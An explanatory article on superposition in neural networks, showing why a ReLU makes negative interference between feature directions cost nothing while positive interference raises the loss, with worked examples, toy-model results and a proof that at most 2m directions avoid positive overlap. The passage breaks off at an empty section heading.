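# Why negative interference is cheap and positive interference costly under ReLU

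## Features, readouts and interference

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for features in these vectors. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog", that the network represents by a number. Networks seem to represent many more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. An active feature then changes the numbers that the network reads back for other features, an effect called interference. Interference can raise or lower a number, and the direction matters a great deal when the number then passes through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

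### Features as directions

Suppose a layer has m neurons, so that its state on a given input is a vector h of m numbers. The usual assumption is that each feature i has a feature direction w_i, a vector in the same space, and that the network writes the feature into h by adding w_i scaled by the feature's value x_i:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

An absent feature has the value zero and adds nothing. It is inactive.

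Feature directions need not line up with neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each have their own neuron, and rotates both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Interference depends on the angles between directions, and a rotation leaves those unchanged.

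The linear representation hypothesis, that networks store features as directions, holds only in part. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many properties that researchers have found as directions in language models, including the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a place. It also lists exceptions, such as some models that lay out the days of the week in a circle. Whether a feature appears as a direction depends a lot on how one defines it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but told "my" stones from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, has clear counterexamples. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, though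 Lee and colleagues object that almost no finding could refute it. The analysis of interference requires only the weak version, applied to the features at hand.

### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. Real networks routinely need more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama 3 8B, a language model, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vector of 4,096 numbers. ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that some of their directions are not at right angles.

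The inner product w_i·w_j measures the overlap between two feature directions. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. When there are n unit vectors in m dimensions and n is larger than m, some overlap is unavoidable. The squared inner products of all ordered pairs of different vectors add up to at least n(n − m)/m, a classical bound that Shi and colleagues restate. Squaring discards the sign, so the bound counts an overlap of 0.5 and one of −0.5 alike. Overlap is easier to tolerate in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that fit in *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

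Overlapping directions are useful only if something can still read the features back. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition as a set of features in which every feature overlaps at least one other and some decoder recovers each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. A thousand directions in a plane would easily meet the first condition but usually fail the second.

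### The ReLU output model

Most of the theory of interference goes back to a very small network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a network can compress n numbers into a vector of only m numbers and recover them. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so the paper uses made-up ones. Each input x is a vector of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In the basic set-up, the features are independent. A feature's activation probability, the chance that it is not zero, is p = 1 − S.

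The uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice, as Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote, and an exponential one would have been equally natural. The features are sparse to reflect real data, where most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The values are also never negative, which matters for the sign of interference.

The network encodes the input as h = Wx, where W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i is the feature direction w_i. For each feature j it then computes a readout, w_j·h + b_j. The inner product measures how far h points along feature j's direction, and the bias b_j is a constant that training can adjust. A ReLU turns the readout into the output x'_j. In one line, the ReLU output model is

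x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the weighted squared error, which is the sum of I_j(x_j − x'_j)² over all features. The weight I_j is the importance of feature j, and in the simplest case it is 1 for every feature.

Using the same matrix for writing and reading makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store, and a negative bias can remove small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU at the end because a real network applies an activation function when it uses its features to compute something.

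Superposition occurred only in the model with a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, identical except that it had no ReLU, and it always stored the m most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU output model did the same when the features were dense but stored more when they were sparse. Given five features of varying importance and two dimensions, it stored two when the features were dense, four at a sparsity of 0.8 and all five at 0.9.

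This proves that superposition can happen in a trained network, but the paper calls it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to large networks. Toy models of this kind are still used. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* to study how to get from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to explaining the network as a whole, a problem they had come to see as central.

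Sparsity determines how often features are active together. With twenty features at S = 0.99, about 82 per cent of inputs are empty, 17 per cent have exactly one active feature (one-sparse inputs), and fewer than 2 per cent have two or more. About nine in ten non-empty inputs are one-sparse. At S = 0.9, 12 per cent of inputs are empty, 27 per cent are one-sparse, and 61 per cent have at least two active features. Conclusions about one-sparse inputs therefore describe the typical non-empty input only when features are rare relative to their number.

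### What a readout contains

To see what feature j's readout contains, put the sum for h into w_j·h + b_j and separate the term that belongs to j from all the others:

w_j·h + b_j = ‖w_j‖²x_j + Σ_{i≠j}(w_i·w_j)x_i + b_j

The term ‖w_j‖²x_j is the signal, the feature's own value multiplied by the squared length of its direction. In trained models that squared length is close to 1 for a feature that the network stores and close to 0 for one that it drops. The sum is the interference, also called crosstalk, and the bias is added to both. Prieto and colleagues write the readout in this form. Shi and colleagues give a more general version for networks that read a feature along a different direction, v_j, from the one they write it along. The interference then depends on the products v_j·w_i, and anything in h that belongs to no known feature adds an error term.

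Each contribution to the interference is x_i, which changes from input to input, times the inner product w_i·w_j, which is fixed once training ends. If feature i is inactive, it contributes nothing because x_i is zero. If it is active, x_i is positive, so the contribution has the same sign as the inner product. Interference is therefore positive and raises the readout when the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, and it is negative and lowers the readout when they are more than 90 degrees apart. When several features are active, their contributions add up, and those of opposite sign partly cancel.

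Some papers use "interference" for the geometry alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* often does, and so does *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which says two directions interfere whenever their inner product is nonzero and identifies positive inner products as the harmful ones. The difference is small in practice, but two overlapping directions do no damage until one of their features is active.

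When a feature is inactive, its signal is zero, so its readout consists only of interference and bias, while the correct output is 0. In the ReLU output model with independent features, this interference is pure noise, because the values of the other features carry no information about x_j. But features in real data can be correlated. When Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the words that occur together in passages of text, an active "December" raised the readout of "Christmas", which helped when both words were present.

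### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows the formula at work. Put three features in a plane, with unit vectors at 0, 60 and 180 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (½, √3/2), w₃ = (−1, 0)

Feature 2's direction is at an acute angle to feature 1's, and feature 3's direction is opposite to feature 1's. All biases are zero and all importances are 1. When only feature 1 is nonzero and its value is 1, the hidden vector is h = w₁ = (1, 0).

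The readout of feature 1 is w₁·h = 1, which is correct. The readout of feature 2 is w₂·h = ½ × 1 + √3/2 × 0 = 0.5, although feature 2 is absent. The readout of feature 3, also absent, is w₃·h = −1. So feature 1 interferes positively with feature 2 and negatively with feature 3. A linear model would return these numbers unchanged, while the ReLU output model replaces the −1 with zero.

| Feature | True value | Readout | Output without ReLU | Squared error | Output with ReLU | Squared error |
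|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0°) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (60°) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 (180°) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.25 | | 0.25 |

Without the ReLU, the readout error at feature 3 is twice that at feature 2 and accounts for four fifths of the total squared error. The ReLU removes the error at feature 3 but leaves the error at feature 2 unchanged. This does not depend on the value chosen for feature 1. At 0.4, the readouts are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4, and the ReLU again removes only the error at feature 3.

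Both errors come from the same active feature and pass through the same function, so we still need to explain why the error at feature 2 survives and the one at feature 3 does not. The observation dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues worked out the loss of the ReLU output model on one-sparse inputs and noted that the ReLU makes negative interference "free" there. They thought this was why the networks they had trained ended up with only negative interference where possible.

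## Why a ReLU charges for one sign of interference only

An absent feature has the value zero, which is also the lowest number a ReLU can return, so the output for that feature can be too high but never too low. This is why, in the example with three directions, the ReLU removed the error at feature 3 but not the one at feature 2.

### The error at an inactive feature

Let z be the total interference in an inactive feature's readout, and set the bias to zero for now. The correct output is 0. A linear readout returns z, so its squared error is z². A ReLU returns max(0, z), so its squared error is max(0, z)². The table also gives each error's slope, its derivative with respect to z, because training follows the slope.

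| Interference z | Squared error, linear | Squared error, ReLU | Slope, linear | Slope, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| +0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

For positive z, the two readouts have the same error. The ReLU does better only for negative z, where it removes the error whatever its size, so −0.8 and −0.3 both produce zero error. If the feature directions were random, positive and negative inner products would be equally common, and the ReLU would halve the average error on one-sparse inputs. Removing the other half requires arranging the directions so that the interference is negative.

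*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls interference alternating when one feature is present and the other absent, and simultaneous when both are present. If features are independent and each is active with a small probability p, the probability of alternating interference is proportional to p and that of simultaneous interference to p², which is why the analysis starts with one-sparse inputs.

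Elhage and colleagues sort the loss of the ReLU output model by the number of active features:

L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + …

Here L₀ is the loss on the empty input and L₁ is the loss on one-sparse inputs, added up over the n features that could be the active one. On the empty input each readout is just the bias, so L₀ is the sum of ReLU(b_j)² and penalises only positive biases. When the active feature has the value 1, the one-sparse loss is

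L₁ = Σ_j I_j(1 − ReLU(‖w_j‖² + b_j))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_i·w_j + b_j)²

The first sum measures how well the model reproduces the active feature. The second sum is the interference term, with one entry for each ordered pair of features. An entry is zero whenever w_i·w_j + b_j is zero or negative. If the biases are zero, every pair of directions at least 90 degrees apart adds nothing to this term. This also holds for active values below 1, since a smaller value shrinks the interference without changing its sign.

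The linear model's loss has the same two parts without the ReLU. With zero biases it is

Σ_j I_j(1 − ‖w_j‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(w_i·w_j)²

When two equally important features share a single dimension, with directions a and −a, the linear loss is 2(1 − a²)² + 2a⁴. At a = 1 the model reproduces each active feature perfectly, but interference adds 2 to the loss. The minimum loss is 1, at a² = ½. Storing one feature at full length and dropping the other also gives a loss of 1, so the linear model gains nothing by storing both. In the ReLU output model, the same pair at a = 1 has a one-sparse loss of zero.

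Three features fit into two dimensions in the same way. Shi and colleagues place three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. When one feature is active with value t, the readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the output is exactly right for any positive t.

### The gradient

The error at feature j when only feature i is active, with the value 1 and a zero bias, is ReLU(w_i·w_j)². Its gradient with respect to w_j is

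2 ReLU(w_i·w_j) w_i

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this vector from w_j, which moves w_j away from w_i. The push is proportional to the overlap, so it weakens as the angle grows, reaches zero at 90 degrees, and stays at zero for larger angles.

In the earlier example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (½, √3/2) have an inner product of 0.5, so the gradient on w₂ is (1, 0). A step of size 0.1 takes w₂ to about (0.4, 0.87), which lowers the inner product to 0.4 and the error from 0.25 to 0.16. The step also shortens w₂ slightly, and the first sum in the loss then pushes its length back up. With the ReLU, the gradient on w₃ = (−1, 0) is zero, so w₃ does not move. In a linear model the gradient on w₃ would be (−2, 0), and the same step would shorten w₃ to (−0.8, 0), weakening feature 3 to reduce its overlap with feature 1.

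Elhage and colleagues compare the one-sparse loss to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons settle on the surface of a sphere. If every stored feature has length one and a zero bias, minimising the interference term also means spreading points over a sphere. But electrons repel at every distance, whereas two feature directions add nothing to the interference term once they are at least 90 degrees apart.

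*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact one-sparse loss for values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. For two hidden dimensions, it also catalogues arrangements at which the gradient is zero. In one of these, two features have such large negative biases that their outputs are always zero. They can then affect the loss only by raising the outputs of other features. Their vectors can therefore move without changing the loss, as long as they stay short enough and at obtuse angles to the two vectors still in use.

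One-sparse training therefore creates no pressure to reduce or increase negative interference, because two directions at 100 degrees produce exactly the same error as two at 180. When trained directions end up exactly opposite each other, the cause must include something beyond the pair's own one-sparse error, such as a lack of room for the other features or the effect of inputs with several active features.

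*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* reports on toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, trained partly on adversarial inputs, which were perturbed to raise the loss. The paper scales the feature directions to length one and, for each feature, adds up the inner products with all other features. The features the models kept had totals near −1, and those they dropped had higher totals, which fits a penalty on positive overlap. A total of −1 can come from antipodal pairs, as the paper interprets it, but also from three directions at 120 degrees, which give each feature a total of −½ − ½ = −1.

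### What a negative bias does

A negative bias lets the ReLU tolerate some positive interference. The output of an inactive feature is ReLU(z + b_j), which is zero as long as z is at most −b_j, so a bias of −0.3 moves the boundary from z = 0 to z = 0.3. But the same bias applies when the feature is active, and the output is then ReLU(‖w_j‖²x_j + b_j). With a bias of −0.3 and a direction of length one, a feature with the value 1 gives an output of 0.7. To compensate, the direction has to grow until ‖w_j‖² + b_j is close to 1 again, but longer directions have larger inner products with their neighbours, which increases interference and offsets part of the added tolerance. The output is also zero for every x_j below −b_j/‖w_j‖², so the network loses weak instances of the feature.

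Chen and colleagues give the lengths and biases at which the gradient is zero for regular polygons in two dimensions. The other columns follow from the length and bias.

| Arrangement | ‖w‖² | Bias | Output for value 1 | Output is zero below | Interference from a neighbour | After the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.37 | −0.28 | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
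| Hexagon | 1.74 | −0.62 | 1.13 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The square has no positive interference and needs no bias. In the pentagon, the bias removes about two thirds of the interference from each neighbour at full strength and all of it from a weak one. Outputs for strong features are slightly above 1 because a single straight line has to fit the whole range. The pentagon's output is too low for values under about 0.76 and too high above that. Elhage and colleagues describe the same compensation, though the sign in their formula, ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i), is right only if the network subtracts the bias.

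For six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues find that the hexagon with biases has a one-sparse loss of 0.048. If all the biases were zero, their formula would give 0.111 for both the best regular hexagon and a square that stores four features and drops two. Without biases, the hexagon's positive interference would therefore cancel the benefit of storing the last two features.

The cut-off for weak features also appears in trained networks. In the toy models of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), outputs stayed at zero when a feature's readout was small. The paper's explanation is that a small readout is more likely to come from interference than from a real feature. When features were active less often during training, interference became rarer, and the outputs started to rise at lower readouts. A ReLU has only one kink, so a network that uses it to suppress weak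 readouts can only fit a straight line to the rest.

### Features that can be negative

The argument so far assumes that feature values are never negative. If feature j instead represents a quantity that can take either sign, such as temperature relative to the average, a readout of −0.8 might be the correct value. A ReLU would set that readout to zero, removing the negative half of the signal along with the negative interference.

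A network can still represent such a quantity with two ReLUs, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) uses the same two terms in a toy model that computes the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In effect, the network replaces one signed feature with two non-negative ones, "above average" and "below average", which are never active together. They need only one dimension if the network writes them in opposite directions.

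The sign of the interfering feature also matters. If feature i takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, an inner product of either −0.5 or +0.5 produces interference of −0.5 half the time and +0.5 the other half. The ReLU still removes the negative cases, but obtuse angles have no advantage because these cases are equally common at both angles.

Some papers state the assumption that inputs are non-negative. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies a network trained to reproduce another network's output after compressing N features into K dimensions. When K is smaller than N, the paper adds a bias and a ReLU at the output, and explains that the ReLU can correct errors because the true input is non-negative. When K equals N, the features do not overlap, and the paper omits the bias and ReLU.

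### Where the loss measures the error

In the ReLU output model, the loss compares the true value with the output after the ReLU. If the loss used the readout before the ReLU, −0.8 would count as an error of 0.64 and the asymmetry would disappear. It also disappears for any later part of a network that uses the readout without first passing it through a ReLU. Activation functions such as leaky ReLU and GELU reduce the asymmetry but don't remove it, because they let some of a negative readout through.

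Shi and colleagues calculate how much this matters for two features that share one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU applied to h recovers feature 1 perfectly unless both features are active, and a ReLU applied to −h does the same for feature 2. This explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95 per cent at p = 0.05 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. The best linear readout of h, with any scale and bias allowed, explains exactly half of the variance at every p.

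Making the features rarer does not help the linear readout. The correct answer for feature 1 is 0 both when h is 0 and when h is −1, where feature 2 is active. A straight line cannot return 0 at both points and 1 at h = 1. The same limit applies to probing, in which researchers test for a feature by fitting a linear readout to a network's hidden vectors. A poor score does not prove that the feature is absent, because the network may recover it accurately with a ReLU.

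### A loss that ignores inactive features

Positive interference increases the loss only if the loss function penalises a network for outputting features that are absent. In the LessWrong post *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed this penalty to challenge the assumptions that the number of features a space can represent depends on how many almost orthogonal directions fit into it, and that superposition requires an activation function.

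The network has 100 features, two dimensions and no ReLU. Every training example has one target feature, with a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each of the other 99 features is present with probability p, but with a value of at most 0.1. The loss is the squared error at the target feature alone.

After training, Roe and Goldstein activated one feature at a time and checked whether its own output was the largest. At p = 0.95, when nearly every feature is present in nearly every example, 31 of the 100 features passed. At p = 0, more than 50 passed. A feature failed when a neighbouring direction was slightly longer than its own. If the 100 directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart, and a neighbour only 0.2 per cent longer produces the larger output.

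Roe and Goldstein conclude that the ReLU in the original model "doesn't do computation as much as it makes interference less punishing". The ReLU brings wrong outputs closer to zero, but the largest output would be the same without it. They spent about 30 hours on the work and call themselves "not confident" in the findings. They also concede that scoring only the target amounts to a hidden selection step, which partly substitutes for a non-linearity.

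Commenters on the post thought that the result depended almost entirely on this step. One had tried almost the same loss at Apollo, an AI safety organisation, and found that ignoring inactive features made the task unrealistically easy, since a network has to read features back with little error as well as store them. Another called the restriction to the target "cheating", because the claim that linear models do not show superposition concerns the reconstruction of all features, and asked why, at p = 0, one could not space arbitrarily many directions evenly around the circle. The authors agreed that one probably could, but did not accept that the set-up was cheating, because real networks might have an effective way to cope with a lot of interference. The commenter then clarified that the loss might still be worth studying.

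The objection about reconstruction is right. If 100 unit vectors are spaced evenly around a circle and one feature is active with the value 1, that feature's output is 1, so the target-only loss is zero. But the other 99 outputs have a total squared error of 49. A ReLU would reduce this to 24 by setting the negative outputs, on the far side of the circle, to zero. A network that returned zero for every feature would have an error of only 1. So the arrangement that solves Roe and Goldstein's task perfectly does far worse on the original task than returning all zeros, with or without a ReLU.

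Their experiment shows that the ReLU only partly explains the asymmetry. With a target-only loss, raising or lowering an inactive feature's readout adds nothing to the loss. The asymmetry appears when the loss penalises false positives and the activation function sets negative readouts to zero.

### Softmax readouts

Roe and Goldstein defend their loss partly by comparing it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct answer, but that probability also depends on the scores of all the other answers, which reintroduces an asymmetry much like the ReLU's.

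A classifier computes a score s_k for each possible answer k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If c is the correct answer, the loss comes to

log(1 + Σ_{k≠c} e^(s_k − s_c))

Each absent answer adds a positive amount to the sum, and the amount shrinks towards zero as that answer's score falls. Suppose the correct answer scores 5 and a single absent answer scores 0, which gives a loss of about 0.007. Interference that lowers the absent answer's score to −3 reduces the loss to 0.0003, a change of less than 0.007. Interference of the same size that raises the score to 3 increases the loss to 0.127, a change of about 0.12.

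A ReLU output model has to return exactly 0 for an absent feature, and the ReLU turns every negative readout into 0. A softmax has no target value for an absent answer's score, which only has to be well below the correct answer's score. The slope of the loss with respect to an absent answer's score equals that answer's probability. This slope is never exactly zero, so training always pushes the score down a little, but the push becomes negligible once the answer is improbable.

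Negative interference does harm when it lowers the correct answer's score. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so lowering the correct answer's score by 3 does the same damage as raising every absent answer's score by 3.

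## How many features can interfere only negatively

In the ReLU output model, a set of features has zero one-sparse loss without any bias if every direction has length one and no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. In a plane, at most four directions can meet this condition, each at a right angle to the next. In general, the limit is two features per dimension.

### The limit and its proof

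Casazza, Tran and Tremain (2019), in *Regular Two-Distance Sets*, prove that a set of non-zero vectors in m dimensions has at most 2m vectors if no two have a positive inner product, and at most m + 1 if every pair has a strictly negative one. The result is older, and they note that it also follows from Rankin's bound on how many caps fit on a sphere.

The proof goes up one dimension at a time. On a line, two non-zero vectors without a positive inner product must point in opposite directions, and a third would have to share a direction with one of them. So the limit for m = 1 is two. In m dimensions, take k vectors v₁, …, v_k that satisfy the condition, scale v₁ to length one, and subtract from each of the others its component along v₁:

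u_i = v_i − (v_i·v₁)v₁

The new vectors are perpendicular to v₁, so they lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions. Their inner products are

u_i·u_j = v_i·v_j − (v_i·v₁)(v_j·v₁)

Both factors of the last product are zero or negative, so the product is zero or positive, and subtracting it cannot make the result positive. The new vectors therefore satisfy the condition too. At most one of them is zero, because u_i is zero only if v_i points exactly opposite to v₁, and two such vectors would have a positive inner product. That leaves at least k − 2 non-zero vectors in m − 1 dimensions. If the limit there is 2(m − 1), then k is at most 2m.

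When all the inner products are strictly negative, they stay strictly negative after the subtraction. None of the new vectors can be zero, since a zero vector has an inner product of zero with everything. Each step down in dimension therefore removes only one vector instead of two, which gives a maximum of m + 1 vectors.

Antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes reach the limit of 2m. *Relating incompatibility, noncommutativity, uncertainty and Kirkwood-Dirac nonclassicality* (2022), a paper on quantum theory, gives this example in proving the same bound for complex vectors. The proof above also shows that no other arrangement reaches the limit. With 2m vectors, each step of the proof must remove two, so the set must contain −v₁ as well as v₁. Every remaining vector is at least 90 degrees from both, so it is perpendicular to both, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining dimensions. A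 network that stores 2m features without positive interference therefore has to store them as antipodal pairs.

The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, but the number of directions with no positive overlap grows only linearly. A hidden vector of 4,096 numbers can fit at most 8,192 directions with no positive overlap.

### Arrangements with fewer features

A regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron, reaches the smaller limit of m + 1. In m dimensions, any two of its m + 1 unit vectors have the inner product −1/m, which is −½ for the triangle and −⅓ for the tetrahedron. *On Embedding Hamming Spheres with Applications to Positive Curvature* (2026) uses such simplices to build sets of vectors with only negative inner products.

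A network can also divide its m dimensions into mutually perpendicular groups and put a simplex in each. A group of d dimensions holds d + 1 features, so r groups hold m + r. With 30 dimensions, a single simplex holds 31 features, ten tetrahedra hold 40, fifteen triangles hold 45 and thirty antipodal pairs hold 60. All four arrangements have a one-sparse loss of zero without a bias.

Directions in the sparser arrangements have some room to turn. In a triangle, one direction can turn by up to 30 degrees before it makes an acute angle with a neighbour. In a square, made of two perpendicular pairs, turning any single direction immediately causes positive interference. Chen and colleagues found in their mathematical analysis that the loss has no smooth expansion around the square, because its right angles lie on the boundary between overlap that adds to the loss and overlap that doesn't.

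### The fifth feature in a plane

Once a network has stored 2m features, any further feature must interfere positively with at least one other. Regular polygons show how large this interference is in a plane. The table gives the sum of one feature's squared inner products with all the others, assuming unit-length directions and no bias. The ReLU column includes only the positive inner products.

| Arrangement | Angle between neighbours | Linear | ReLU |
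|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 120° | 0.5 | 0 |
| Square | 90° | 1 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 72° | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Hexagon | 60° | 2 | 0.5 |
| Octagon | 45° | 3 | 1 |

Each added feature raises the average interference under a linear readout by 0.5. Regular polygons meet the lower bound on total squared overlap that Shi and colleagues restate, so no other arrangement of the same number of unit vectors in the plane has a lower average. With a ReLU, the first four features add no error on one-sparse inputs. The ReLU output model therefore does equally well with the triangle and the square on these inputs, although the square has twice as much interference under a linear readout. The choice between them then depends on how many features need to be stored and on inputs with several active features.

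The pentagon adds little loss per feature, but it is better than dropping the fifth feature only if its total loss is lower. If dropping one feature gives a loss of 1, a pentagon with directions of length one gives 0.95, and shortening the directions reduces this to 0.80. With the lengths and negative biases that Chen and colleagues found for the pentagon, their loss formula gives 0.24. Most of the benefit of storing a fifth feature therefore depends on the bias.

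The formula shows how the bias does this. Let g be the inner product of two directions and b the bias of the inactive feature, with b zero or negative. Averaged over active values between 0 and 1, and up to a constant factor, the interference costs

(g + b)³/g if g is greater than −b, and nothing otherwise

With no bias, this loss is g². In the pentagon, g is 0.42 and b is −0.28, so the bias reduces the loss from 0.18 to 0.007.

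Elhage and colleagues trained a network on this case, with five features in two dimensions, each active in 5 per cent of inputs. The features formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other four moved closer to it. At some point the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. The change was abrupt because it happened where the loss curves of the two arrangements crossed.

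### Pairs beyond the limit

A network cannot keep the full benefit of antipodal pairs while adding more and more of them, because at most m pairs can be perpendicular to one another in m dimensions. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024), an informal note by a mathematician, starts from randomly chosen directions and doubles the number of stored features by giving each direction an exact opposite. The calculation assumes that every pair is perpendicular to all other features, so it applies to at most m pairs. Edmonds also says that his final comparison with the 2022 experiments gives a wrong result and that the analysis must contain an error.

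If the axes of two pairs, ±u and ±v, are not perpendicular, half of the interference between the pairs is always positive. For example, if u and v have a dot product of 0.2, then so do −u and −v, while u and −v have a dot product of −0.2, as do −u and v.

Suppose that n features form n/2 pairs and meet the lower bound on total squared overlap. The linear sum for each feature is then n/m − 1, of which its partner contributes 1. The ReLU removes the partner's contribution and half of the rest, which leaves n/(2m) − 1, matching the hexagon and octagon in the table. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, the sum falls from 12.3 to 5.7. An arrangement without pairs, in which positive and negative overlaps are equally strong, would have a sum of 6.2. Pairing lowers the sum by half a unit per feature at any n, so it matters less as n grows. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, a typical overlap is only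 about 0.18, and a modest negative bias can remove much of the interference from a single active feature.

### The experiment with 400 features

In their main experiment on the geometry of superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU output models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. Within each model, all features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and the sparsity varied between models.

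To estimate how many features a model stored, they added up the squared lengths of its feature directions. This sum, written ‖W‖²_F, is also the sum of all squared entries of W. Each stored feature adds about 1 and each dropped one about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing the number of dimensions by it gives the dimensions per feature:

D* = m/‖W‖²_F

As the features became rarer, D* stuck at 1 and then ½ rather than falling smoothly. A value of 1 corresponds to 30 stored features and ½ to 60, which is exactly 2m. Elhage and colleagues inspected the weights at ½ and found antipodal pairs, an arrangement the models kept over a wide range of sparsities.

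The 2m limit probably explains the plateau. Sixty features can share 30 dimensions without adding any loss on one-sparse inputs, but adding a sixty-first causes positive interference. Although one-sparse inputs are rare with 400 features, since an average input has four active features even at S = 0.99, dropped features add nothing to the hidden vector. At this sparsity, about 88 per cent of inputs have at most one of the 60 stored features active. Even when several are active, each affects only its own partner, because the pairs lie on perpendicular axes.

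D* is an average over the whole network. To see how individual features share space, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖w_i‖²/Σ_j(ŵ_i·w_j)²

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all features together occupy its direction. A feature perpendicular to all others has dimensionality 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, the feature and its partner each add 1 to the denominator, so the dimensionality is ½. In a triangle, each of the two others adds ¼, which gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. In a pentagon, the others add 1.5 altogether, which gives ⅖.

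When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature, the points clustered at these fractions and a few others. The last column of the table below follows from the inner products or from the 2m limit.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Feature dimensionality | Positive interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ | No |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ | No |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | ½ | No |
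| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ | Yes |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ | Yes |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Its eight vertices represent eight features in three dimensions, where at most six can avoid positive interference.

Shi and colleagues point out that feature dimensionality is the same quantity as "feature capacity" in other work, and that the dimensionalities of all features add up to at most m. Elhage and colleagues observed that the total seems to reach m when the features are packed efficiently. In that case, an average dimensionality below ½ means that the network stores more than 2m features, so some of the interference must be positive.

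A single feature's dimensionality doesn't show the sign of its interference, because the formula squares every overlap. Two features with the *same* direction also have dimensionality ½, although each activates the other at full strength, so the antipodal pairs were identifiable only from the weights. D* has a different weakness, because it relies on stored directions having length one. Each direction in Chen and colleagues' pentagon has a squared length of 1.37, so D* would be 0.29 for a plane with five features, while D_i is still 0.4.

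Some shapes were missing from the plot. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere settle into a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. If five features in this arrangement shared the three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of ⅗. Elhage and colleagues found points at ⅔ and ½ instead, because the equator forms a triangle and the poles form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. The triangle holds three features in two dimensions and the pair holds two in one, all without positive interference. Elhage and colleagues thought training might favor perpendicular groups because they prevent many features from interfering at once.

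They also warned that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly specific to the toy model. The shapes depend on the objective. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small separate groups.

### How training reaches these arrangements

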